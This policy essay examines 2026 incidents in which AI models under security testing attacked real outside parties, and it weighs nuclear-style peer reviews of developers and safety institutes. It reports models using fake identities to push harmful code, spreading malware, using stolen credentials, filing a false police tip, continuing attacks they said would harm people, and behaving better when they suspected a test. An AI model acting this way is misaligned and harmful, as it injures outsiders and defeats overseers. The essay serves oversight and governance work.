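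The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident on 4 August. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, a model used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

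Nine of the 10 runs involved one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in 21 percent of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models had no such runs, but they shared only 44 between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved one time in ten would still have a 39 percent chance of getting through nine runs without an incident:

(1 − 0.1)^9 ≈ 0.39

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites a Reuters story of 5 August about a Meta model that had hacked another company during testing. Meta published a post that month about a problem with an outside firm's test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model. In September Google told NBC News that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. Both companies seem to have investigated their own cases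 without announcing an outside review.

### Fast disclosure, slow discovery

Anthropic and AISI gave enough dates to show where the time went.

| Case | First event | Discovery | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

AISI and Anthropic both published their first reports within about a week of discovery. AISI noticed its problem after three days because its security staff saw unusual data leaving a test machine, but Anthropic took roughly three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to find the fourth. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem, much as Belgian inspectors found the flaws at Doel 3 because of cracks in a French reactor.

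The fourth incident also shows that an outside review can help before it begins. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records in which a model had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models and was preparing to investigate.

Anthropic wrote in September that it had then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This is good evidence that few similar cases remained, but weaker evidence about cases that looked different, because the known incidents were the only check on the method.

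In October Anthropic disclosed a larger number of less serious cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In one, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

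### Anthropic's two accounts

In July Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It argued that the models had been set up wrongly and had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It also found it somewhat encouraging that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

Anthropic abandoned much of this in September. It now thought the models had been reckless and biased towards interpretations of the evidence that let them continue the task. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Even the newest model's decision to stop looked like luck, because when researchers reran the model from earlier points in the record, it usually kept attacking.

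The first account relied mainly on the reasoning notes a model writes as it works. These have the same weakness as a regulator's national report, since the party under examination wrote them. For the second account, Anthropic's researchers changed the evidence shown to the model, reran it, and examined its internal activity. Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

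Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public within six weeks, before METR had reported anything. Still, its first account was more favourable to its models, and it appeared when most newspapers were covering the story. The company's first comment on the British incident was also about the tests rather than the model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely.

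### The institute that investigated itself

In its August report, AISI acknowledged its own part in the incident. Its staff had given the models open internet access and had not told them to avoid targets outside the exercise. A mistake in some of the prompts led the model to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI had earlier judged these risks acceptable, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

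AISI also had a recent warning. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a post reporting that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but in both cases the model reaches its goal in a way the testers did not intend.

In October AISI published a second, more detailed investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary Mythos 5 had kept of its own work and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued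 in three of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that the attack would harm a real person.

Anthropic had found a similar pattern in a different incident using its own methods, so the finding does not depend on one investigator. The finding also suggests that AISI was not lenient toward a company whose cooperation it needs. AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements with their developers, CTech reported, so a developer could stop providing it.

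But who reviewed the institute? Several bodies were involved, though none had published an independent verdict on AISI's conduct by November.

**The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)**, another British government body, helped AISI tighten its security, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also warned publicly that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). This was advice to everyone who develops or uses AI, not a finding about AISI.

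Anthropic analysed the same test records as AISI and published its results on the same day. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concentrates on the behaviour of Anthropic's model. A few researchers on each side could read the complete records, and a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. Anthropic had good reason to point out AISI's mistakes, but it was also a party to the incident.

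AISI announced in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and was still discussing the scope. In November, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the records with METR.

The **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is AISI's counterpart. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) lists CAISI among the bodies that AISI brought in "for coordination". Coordinating with a foreign institute is useful, but it is not the same as being reviewed by one.

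AISI had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its testing. It had effectively decided for itself, with the NCSC's help, that it was safe to continue. Electrabel could not make that decision alone at Doel 3, because it had to convince FANC, which sent it back for more evidence. AISI's decision may well have been right, since it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designed tests. But the outside review that might have confirmed this was not yet finished.

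### Where the investigators disagreed

Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worse than any other model they tested, and that newer Claude models attacked less often. They disagreed about why (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

Anthropic thought better training was at least part of the explanation. In September it reported that adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not seen. AISI's investigators were less sure, because the newer models also noticed more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks conduct rather than skill, in only 2 percent of samples.

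AISI and Anthropic also had different ideas about where the bad reasoning came from. AISI's investigators suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records but saw no increase during training, which counts against this explanation. Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

Only Anthropic had the training records, so AISI could not check the explanation it had proposed. This obstacle is more basic than the ones foreign reviewers faced in 2012, when a Spanish reviewer who doubted a Belgian flood estimate could at least ask for the calculation.

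### What METR could see

METR was the main outside investigator in these cases, and its access depended on what each company agreed to.

In the OpenAI case, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another American research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days. A stress test team spent up to 32 person-days in one country. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined events between 26 June and 13 July, when OpenAI's agents had used a shared message board to coordinate their attack. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue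 AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

The stated terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four Claude incidents were more generous. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR could read records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. METR had apparently not published its findings on the incidents by early December.

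Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show why publication rights matter as much as access. In one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing.

Reviewers saw much more for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers about the removal, but they still could not check most of its conclusions. The other review gave readers everything its reviewers had written, though about a document that Anthropic had chosen.

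METR has asked for more. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete records of the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar behaviour
- ideally, see what happens when developers remove parts of that data and retrain

The last two could help settle the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI. Anthropic's summary of its agreement with METR mentions records and employees, but not training data.

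Outsiders who have no agreement with a company can sometimes find incidents too. In September Transluce, a research organisation, reported traces of early hacking attempts by AI agents on urlquery.net, a public service for checking suspicious web addresses. Such evidence doesn't require a company's permission, but it covers only what agents happen to leave in public.

### What EU law requires

The EU is the clearest example of a government that can demand an account of such an incident. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the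 environment.

Under this definition, the British incident would probably not have counted, because the maintainer refused the code. In Anthropic's worst case, harmful software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. It is debatable whether that is serious harm to property, and whether the definition covers an internal test of a model that is not yet on sale. A law that applies only after serious harm will exclude many of the near misses from which investigators could learn most.

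In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply, and the code adds deadlines. Signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promise a first report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic published its July account six days after finding the incidents. The account listed the organisations Anthropic had notified and did not mention a regulator, but the company may have reported to the AI Office confidentially. The Act does not require the Office to publish such reports.

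Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legally, the Office is in a far stronger position than METR, because a company cannot end an investigation by withdrawing consent. But the Office has had these powers for only a few months and doesn't seem to have used them publicly on any of the 2026 incidents.

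The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in running power grids, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days, and shorter for deaths or disrupted infrastructure. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review, so for now the rules on general-purpose models matter more.

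### The institutes' network and its joint tests

The closest AI equivalent of ENSREG is a network of government institutes. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members compare ways of testing models, and most of them have no power to give developers orders. AISI published an account of the network's meeting in Seoul on 23 July 2026, five days before it discovered its own incident.

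In the network's first joint test, a 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a text it had been given. They reported that small differences in method, or in how engineers had optimised the model to run, could change the results. A later exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Its stated aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

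AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 shows how easily results can depend on method. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether an attack would cause harm, six of seven often said it would and attacked anyway. When they asked simply whether the maintainer was a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. In separate tests, an older Claude model reached the limit of the text it could process before the test ended in 153 of 200 runs. The investigators thought longer runs might have produced more misconduct. Another institute could have reported quite different figures for the same models by asking the other question or allowing longer runs.

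Europe's nuclear regulators had the same problem with flood margins, which operators calculated differently. The institutes have an advantage because they can often rerun the same test on the same model, whereas regulators can't repeat a flood. If two institutes disagree, they can exchange code and find out why.

Pairs of institutes have also worked together. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. In 2026 they assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI signed agreements with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany in June.

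All of this work examines models or methods. None of the joint exercises seems to have checked whether member institutes run their own tests safely, which was the weakness that AISI's incident exposed. After the incidents, no government seems to have publicly called for institutes to review one another.

### American commitments and bills

Most of the companies involved are American, and in December 2026 their main federal commitments were voluntary. In September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of all kinds. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

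Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards they will be audited against are set. An auditor paid by the company it reviews also has a reason to be lenient, as in financial auditing. Still, an auditor who checked might have noticed earlier that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet.

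Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to go further and are sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act. Two days after AISI's report, Lieu argued that its findings made it more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year, according to Forkast.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three other proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders.

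None of the three proposals was law in early December. The SAFE AI Act would help investigations the most, because evaluators already inside a company would not have to negotiate access after an incident. But those evaluators would work beside the same engineers every day, so reviewers would eventually have to ask whether the evaluators had grown too close to the company. Most of the draft Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

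## Whether a comparable review could follow a major AI incident

The stress tests needed an accident that frightened every government at once, regulators who could make operators answer their questions, and people who already knew how to compare different countries' rules. By December 2026, some of these conditions existed for AI, mostly in Europe and mostly in a weaker form. People everywhere also use the same few AI models, which gives AI regulators an advantage that nuclear regulators never had.

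### An alarm and an order

Fukushima alarmed all of Europe's governments in the same week, and their leaders ordered the tests two weeks later. The break-ins of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so they were arguably a broader warning than an accident at one plant. Yet no group of governments seems to have ordered a joint review. Nobody had died, and there was no television footage of an explosion. Zaheed Kara points out in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public knew of the incidents only through independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

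*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, compares the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19. It concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if the problem is undeniable, it harms all major powers equally, experts in the field already have standing, and governments already have a way to coordinate. The pandemic was large enough but produced few lasting international arrangements, partly because governments disputed its origin and blamed one another.

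The harm from Fukushima fell almost entirely on Japan, but European governments acted anyway because their own voters lived near reactors. Equal exposure to a risk may therefore matter more than equal harm, and AI largely meets that condition. Blame is the bigger problem. If a Chinese model disabled an American port, the US government would probably consider sanctions long before inviting foreigners to review its own oversight of AI.

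The European Council ordered the 2011 stress tests, and no worldwide body has that role for AI. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the two countries' presidents ended their summit that week without a formal AI agreement. Beijing would learn from an alert only that something had happened. Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, has urged the leading AI nations to agree on safety principles before a crisis, since nuclear safety rules came only after Hiroshima, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary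 Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*. For now, the EU's leaders are the most likely source of a mandate for a review, because they have given one before.

### Common standards, legal powers and people

WENRA was twelve years old when it drafted the stress test questions, and it had published its reference levels six years earlier. The institutes' network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, was less than two years old in July 2026, when it completed its first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define the purpose of a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep logs.

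The network's guidance explains how to measure, but it doesn't set safety requirements. WENRA's levels also stated what a plant must have, so reviewers could criticize a country whose plants lacked it. A reviewer using the network's guidance could fault an institute for keeping poor logs, but not for passing a dangerous model.

The EU is well ahead on legal powers. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Office had begun to enforce the AI Act and had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026),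 both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient. An institute that depends on goodwill could ask for more documents but could not require them. FANC had similarly found Electrabel's first safety case for Doel 3 insufficient.

The reach of the Office's powers is disputed. Some lawyers say the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope, and the models escaped during tests. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had filed no formal report on the separate RubyGems incident, although the Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not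 meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Europe found 80 reviewers for its nuclear plants within months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the non-profits and government institutes specialising in safety testing of the most advanced AI models probably employ only a few hundred people full time. If the figure is 300, a review team of 80 would take more than a quarter of them away from their work when governments most wanted new tests. A review could manage with fewer of these specialists if it borrowed people from related fields. Security auditing, for example, is a mature profession, and its auditors could check whether a test machine has an open internet connection without being experts on language models.

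The European Commission's research centre provided the secretariat for the 2012 review. Britain has coordinated the network of AI safety institutes since December 2025, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025), but the network doesn't seem to have published its own budget. Funding is probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because a review of a few companies would take far less work than the 500 person-years that went into the stress tests.

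### The same models in every country

In 2012, a reviewer who compared Belgium's flood margins with Finland's was comparing different coasts, reactors and methods of calculation. A low margin might reflect lax regulation or just a low-lying site. AI institutes, by contrast, could all examine the same model in the same month. If nine of them found that it would attack a real company and the tenth did not, the tenth could not attribute the difference to local conditions.

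Chance is still an excuse, however, unless the institutes run enough tests. Suppose two institutes each run the same test 43 times, as AISI did with Mythos 5, on a model that truly misbehaves 21 percent of the time. By the usual 95 percent standard, luck alone could separate their results by up to about 17 percentage points:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.21 × 0.79 / 43) ≈ 0.17

One institute could report 13 percent and the other 29 percent without either having made a mistake. Each would need about 510 runs to distinguish a gap of five percentage points from chance. That is practical for short tests, but much less so for tests in which an agent works for hours.

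The institutes could also test one another blind. A developer could train a harmless model with a known defect, such as a tendency to copy passwords it comes across, and give it to every institute without revealing the defect. The share of institutes that found it would be better evidence of their skill than the 17 national reports were of nuclear regulators' skill. Nobody could hide a crack in a reactor vessel to test whether an inspector would find it. A blind test would not show whether an institute would publish an embarrassing result about a company it depends on, so reviewers would also need to read the institute's drafts and correspondence.

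The network's institutes do not have equal access to AI models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and China is not a member. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models under agreements with developers, while most of the others can examine only models that are on sale or that anyone can download. However rigorous its tests, an institute that uses a public service with the misuse filters on will find less than one that can switch them off. Developers would have to give every institute the same access, or the comparison would mostly reflect differences in the institutes' agreements with them.

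The concentration of developers also removes the reciprocity behind the stress tests. In 2012, most countries were both reviewers and reviewed, and each accepted foreign questions partly because it could ask its own. In an AI review, the United States would supply most of the companies and receive most of the criticism. Like Austria in 2012, the other members would have fewer reasons to be polite, which would improve their questions, but Washington would have fewer reasons to take part. The U.S. institute, CAISI, has promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). The United States is also missing from AISI's published list of participants in the network's third joint exercise.

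### One case worked through

Suppose that in 2027 an agent built on an American company's newest model escapes from a security test. While looking for passwords, it disables the computer systems of a firm that schedules freight trains in Germany, Poland and the Czech Republic. Rail freight there stops for two days, and several hospitals postpone operations because supplies have not arrived.

Governments would first have to find out whose agent caused the incident, whereas in 2011 everyone knew which plant had exploded. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public learned only five days later that OpenAI's models were responsible. It might also be unclear whether the company responsible had a duty to report the incident. The AI Act counts a disruption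 of critical infrastructure as a serious incident only if it is irreversible, so a rail stoppage that ended within days would not qualify on that ground. Lawyers would have to argue from the harm to patients or property instead.

The European Council then asks for a review of every developer whose models could do the same thing. The authors of the specification could copy Gupta's best idea, which was to ignore the cause and take the failures as given. Each developer would assume that its defences fail one after another:

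1. The test environment has an open route to the internet.
2. The model mistakes real systems for part of the exercise, or does not care about the difference.
3. The automated monitor misses the first unauthorised action.
4. It is Saturday night, and nobody is watching the run.
5. The usual command to stop the agent does not work.

At each stage, the developer would report how long its staff would take to notice and stop the agent, and what the agent could do in that time. These figures would partly answer the objection that AI has no agreed measure of margin. The margin would be the time an agent needs to cause serious harm minus the time the developer needs to stop it. If an agent can reach an outside company in six hours and staff read the logs once a day, the margin could be as low as minus 18 hours. With hourly checks and a prompt response, it would be about plus five hours.

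These figures would be only as reliable as the tests behind them, and a newer model might need two hours for what took its predecessor six. The measure also covers only escapes, so it would be useless after an incident in which a model helped someone make a weapon or gave thousands of people the same bad medical advice. But the stress tests had no agreed European margin either, and they still revealed plants whose operators had never calculated one. In 2026 AISI took three days to notice its own incident and Anthropic took months, so both would have had a large negative margin on this scale.

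The table sets a possible timetable beside the nuclear one.

| Step | Stress tests (days after the accident) | AI case (days after the incident) |
|---|---|---|
| Common specification | 74 | 14 |
| Self-assessments by operators or developers | 234 | 45 |
| National reports | 295 | 75 |
| Peer review report | 412 | 110 |
| Action plans | 661 | 140 |

The most obvious objection is that such a review would be too slow. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, and the British institute was testing GPT-6 Astra before the end of the year. If a developer replaces its leading model every four months, a peer review report on the nuclear timetable would arrive after the developer had replaced that model three times. On the faster timetable, it would arrive just before the next release.

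Developers could probably complete the self-assessment in a month. Anthropic's first search of its test records took about a day but missed some relevant ones, so the specification should require a second search by a different method. The institutes would spend their 30 days checking the developers' figures and rerunning some of their tests. Each institute that tests unreleased models would also have to report on itself, including who watches its runs, what its test machines can reach, and when it last reconsidered the risk. Those answers would be the AI equivalent of a regulator's national report, and AISI's incident showed why reviewers need them.

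The foreign review would have to shrink the most. Thirty reviewers working for 25 days would supply 750 person-days, a little over a quarter of the reviewers' time in 2012. They would not need to visit every participating country, because most of the evidence would be at about half a dozen companies and two or three institutes. The review could also omit the rehearsal and the second public meeting. It should keep the written questions, which take little time and allow sceptics from small countries to take part.

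Governments would have to clear reviewers and agree on a specification before an incident, because both steps would be hard to shorten afterwards. Reviewers need security clearance and contracts before they can read a developer's records, and the European regulators took 74 days to agree on a specification even though they had WENRA's draft. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements for use in a crisis. They cite an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which negotiators had drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016. Preparing a ten-page specification and a list of 60 cleared experts would take much less work than preparing a treaty.

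A more basic reply to the objection about speed is that a developer changes its test environments, monitoring and log-reading habits more slowly than its model, which it may change three times a year. A finding that nobody watches the runs at night therefore remains useful after the next release, and for longer than a finding that a particular model attacks in 21 percent of runs.

### A European review or one by the network

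Either the EU or the network could run this case, and they would be good at different parts of it.

| | EU review | Network review |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | The European Council | Ten members, each deciding for itself |
| Access to developers | Legal demands by the AI Office, within disputed limits | Voluntary agreements, mostly with two institutes |
| Oversight under review | The AI Office | The members' institutes |
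| Secretariat | The European Commission | Britain, as coordinator |
| Power to enforce the findings | Orders and fines | None |

In the 2012 nuclear review, the Commission's experts questioned national regulators and could compare 17 countries. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission's AI Office supervises developers across the whole Union. National experts would therefore have to review the Commission, and would have no second European regulator to compare it with. The AI Act's scientific panel could supply some reviewers, but it advises the same office. The EU could still run a useful stress test of the developers, but it would involve very little peer review.

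The network could provide the comparison, since several institutes would test the same models, but it could not compel a company to answer. Signed agreements between governments do not provide that power. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts joint investigations as part of the cross-border capacity it assesses, but a memorandum or joint statement is enough to meet one of its criteria. As coordinator, Britain would also be organising a review of its own institute. ENSREG had a similar conflict and reduced it by putting people from several countries on the Peer Review Board.

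Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that London is currently the best place for an independent appraisal after the next crisis, because Washington and Brussels both respect Britain's AISI. That is a good argument for letting AISI investigate a developer, but a poor one for letting it chair a review of institutes, at least until an outsider has published a verdict on the July incident.

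In the most promising arrangement, the AI Office would use its powers to obtain the developers' answers, and experts from the network would review those answers and one another's tests. The Office would need permission to share confidential documents with people from outside the EU, which officials can negotiate in a quiet year but probably not in the two weeks after an incident. If no such arrangement exists when an incident happens, an EU-only review is the more likely outcome, because it depends on one political decision and on powers that the Commission already has.

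### A nearer model in cybersecurity law

The EU already has peer reviews in cybersecurity, which has similar problems of secrecy and speed. NIS2, its main cybersecurity directive, provides for reviews of member states' cybersecurity policies and capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and at least two other member states must supply the experts (RGPD, *Article 19 Peer reviews*, which reproduces the text). Cyprus volunteered for the first pilot, with Greece, Italy and Luxembourg as reviewers and the Commission as an observer. The Digital Security Authority, the Cypriot regulator, describes its role as that of the "learner peer", which gives little reason to expect a tough review.

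A stricter scheme, with mandatory reviews, covers the national authorities that supervise cybersecurity certificates. The European Commission and authorities from two other countries carry out each review, and all 27 member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway must be reviewed between 2026 and 2030. According to *The concept of Peer Reviews*, published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reviewers check whether an authority keeps its certification work separate from its supervision and whether it properly monitors and enforces manufacturers' obligations.

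Those questions are more relevant to an AI institute than anything in the stress tests. The reviewers examine the authority itself, including its independence, rather than inferring this from a report on a plant's flood defences. The fixed rota also means that a regulator cannot avoid a second visit by not requesting one, as was possible in Japan.

The visits are short, though. ENISA's *Planning of Peer Reviews for 2026* schedules two days for each of that year's six reviews, compared with six days for the 2007 mission to Japan. It lists three reviews as completed (Slovakia, Germany and Malta), with a public summary for the first two. Four of the six reviews planned for 2027 will last five days, possibly because two days were judged too short.

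Neither scheme is designed to respond to an incident. Germany's authority was reviewed in May 2026 and does not have to be reviewed again until 2031, even if an incident occurs before then. Lawmakers who wanted an AI version could combine the certification scheme's compulsory review schedule with the clause in the 2014 nuclear directive that requires a country to invite foreign reviewers "without undue delay" after an accident. The AI version would bind only authorities in Europe. It would affect the American developers indirectly, because the AI Office would have to show reviewers what it had asked the developers and what they had replied.

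### Who has proposed borrowing from nuclear safety

Few of the many people who look to nuclear history for lessons about AI have considered the European stress tests. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and does not discuss the tests as a precedent. Most of the works concern nuclear weapons, arms control or the IAEA as a model for a world agency. A relatively new group draws on the safety regulation of nuclear power and other high-risk industries. In that group, Judge and colleagues, Manheim and colleagues, and Ortega all stress the need for a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. Ortega also takes nuclear and aviation investigations of accidents and near misses as a model for AI.

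Some other proposals resemble peer review but don't call it that. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would build on the institutes' network. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that under a treaty, institutes would probably have to recognise one another's evaluation results. This may be the strongest practical argument for reviewing institutes, because a government would be unwise to accept another country's evaluation of a model without knowing how carefully its institute works. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) recommends that institutes do the most critical audits themselves, as in nuclear power and aviation, and check the quality of audits by others.

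GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, including those during training or testing, followed by plans to fix what went wrong. This would include most of the steps in the freight train case, but for only one developer at a time. In the stress tests, operators across the EU had to answer questions about their plants after an accident at another company's plant.

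Hatz cites critics of the nuclear analogy, including Kaushik, Stewart, Sepasspour, Scharre, Boudreaux and colleagues, and Klyman and Piliero. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, that people disagree about the risks, and that the field moves too fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

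Several of these objections have little force against a peer review. Software is hard to detect, which matters a great deal to an inspector counting hidden weapons but much less to one reading an institute's logs with its permission. In the stress tests, private and state-owned operators answered the same questions. Governments' disagreement about the risks is a more serious objection. In 2011 nobody disputed that a plant without power would melt its fuel, or that this was bad. Governments that cannot agree on whether a model's escape is a disaster or a minor early fault will have trouble agreeing on ten pages of questions about it.

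### Secrecy, dependence and false comfort

A developer's records contain trade secrets, and an institute's tests may contain instructions for an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China could not accept an agreement that gave outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. In a 2024 study summarised by Hatz, Ding found from the history of American nuclear safety cooperation that countries need a high degree of trust before they share complex safety technology, because each risks exposing something sensitive.

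Separate rules for what reviewers may read and what they may publish would ease the problem of secrecy. According to AISI, Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly but withhold weapons and hacking data. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* provides for peer reviews without changing the law on classified information. A review of how institutes work would also require access to less secret information than a review of models. For example, reviewers can find out whether anybody was watching a test without seeing the attack code. Secrecy would remain a strong objection to including China. Foreign institutes can test Chinese models that anyone may download, but they cannot test how the developers contain them.

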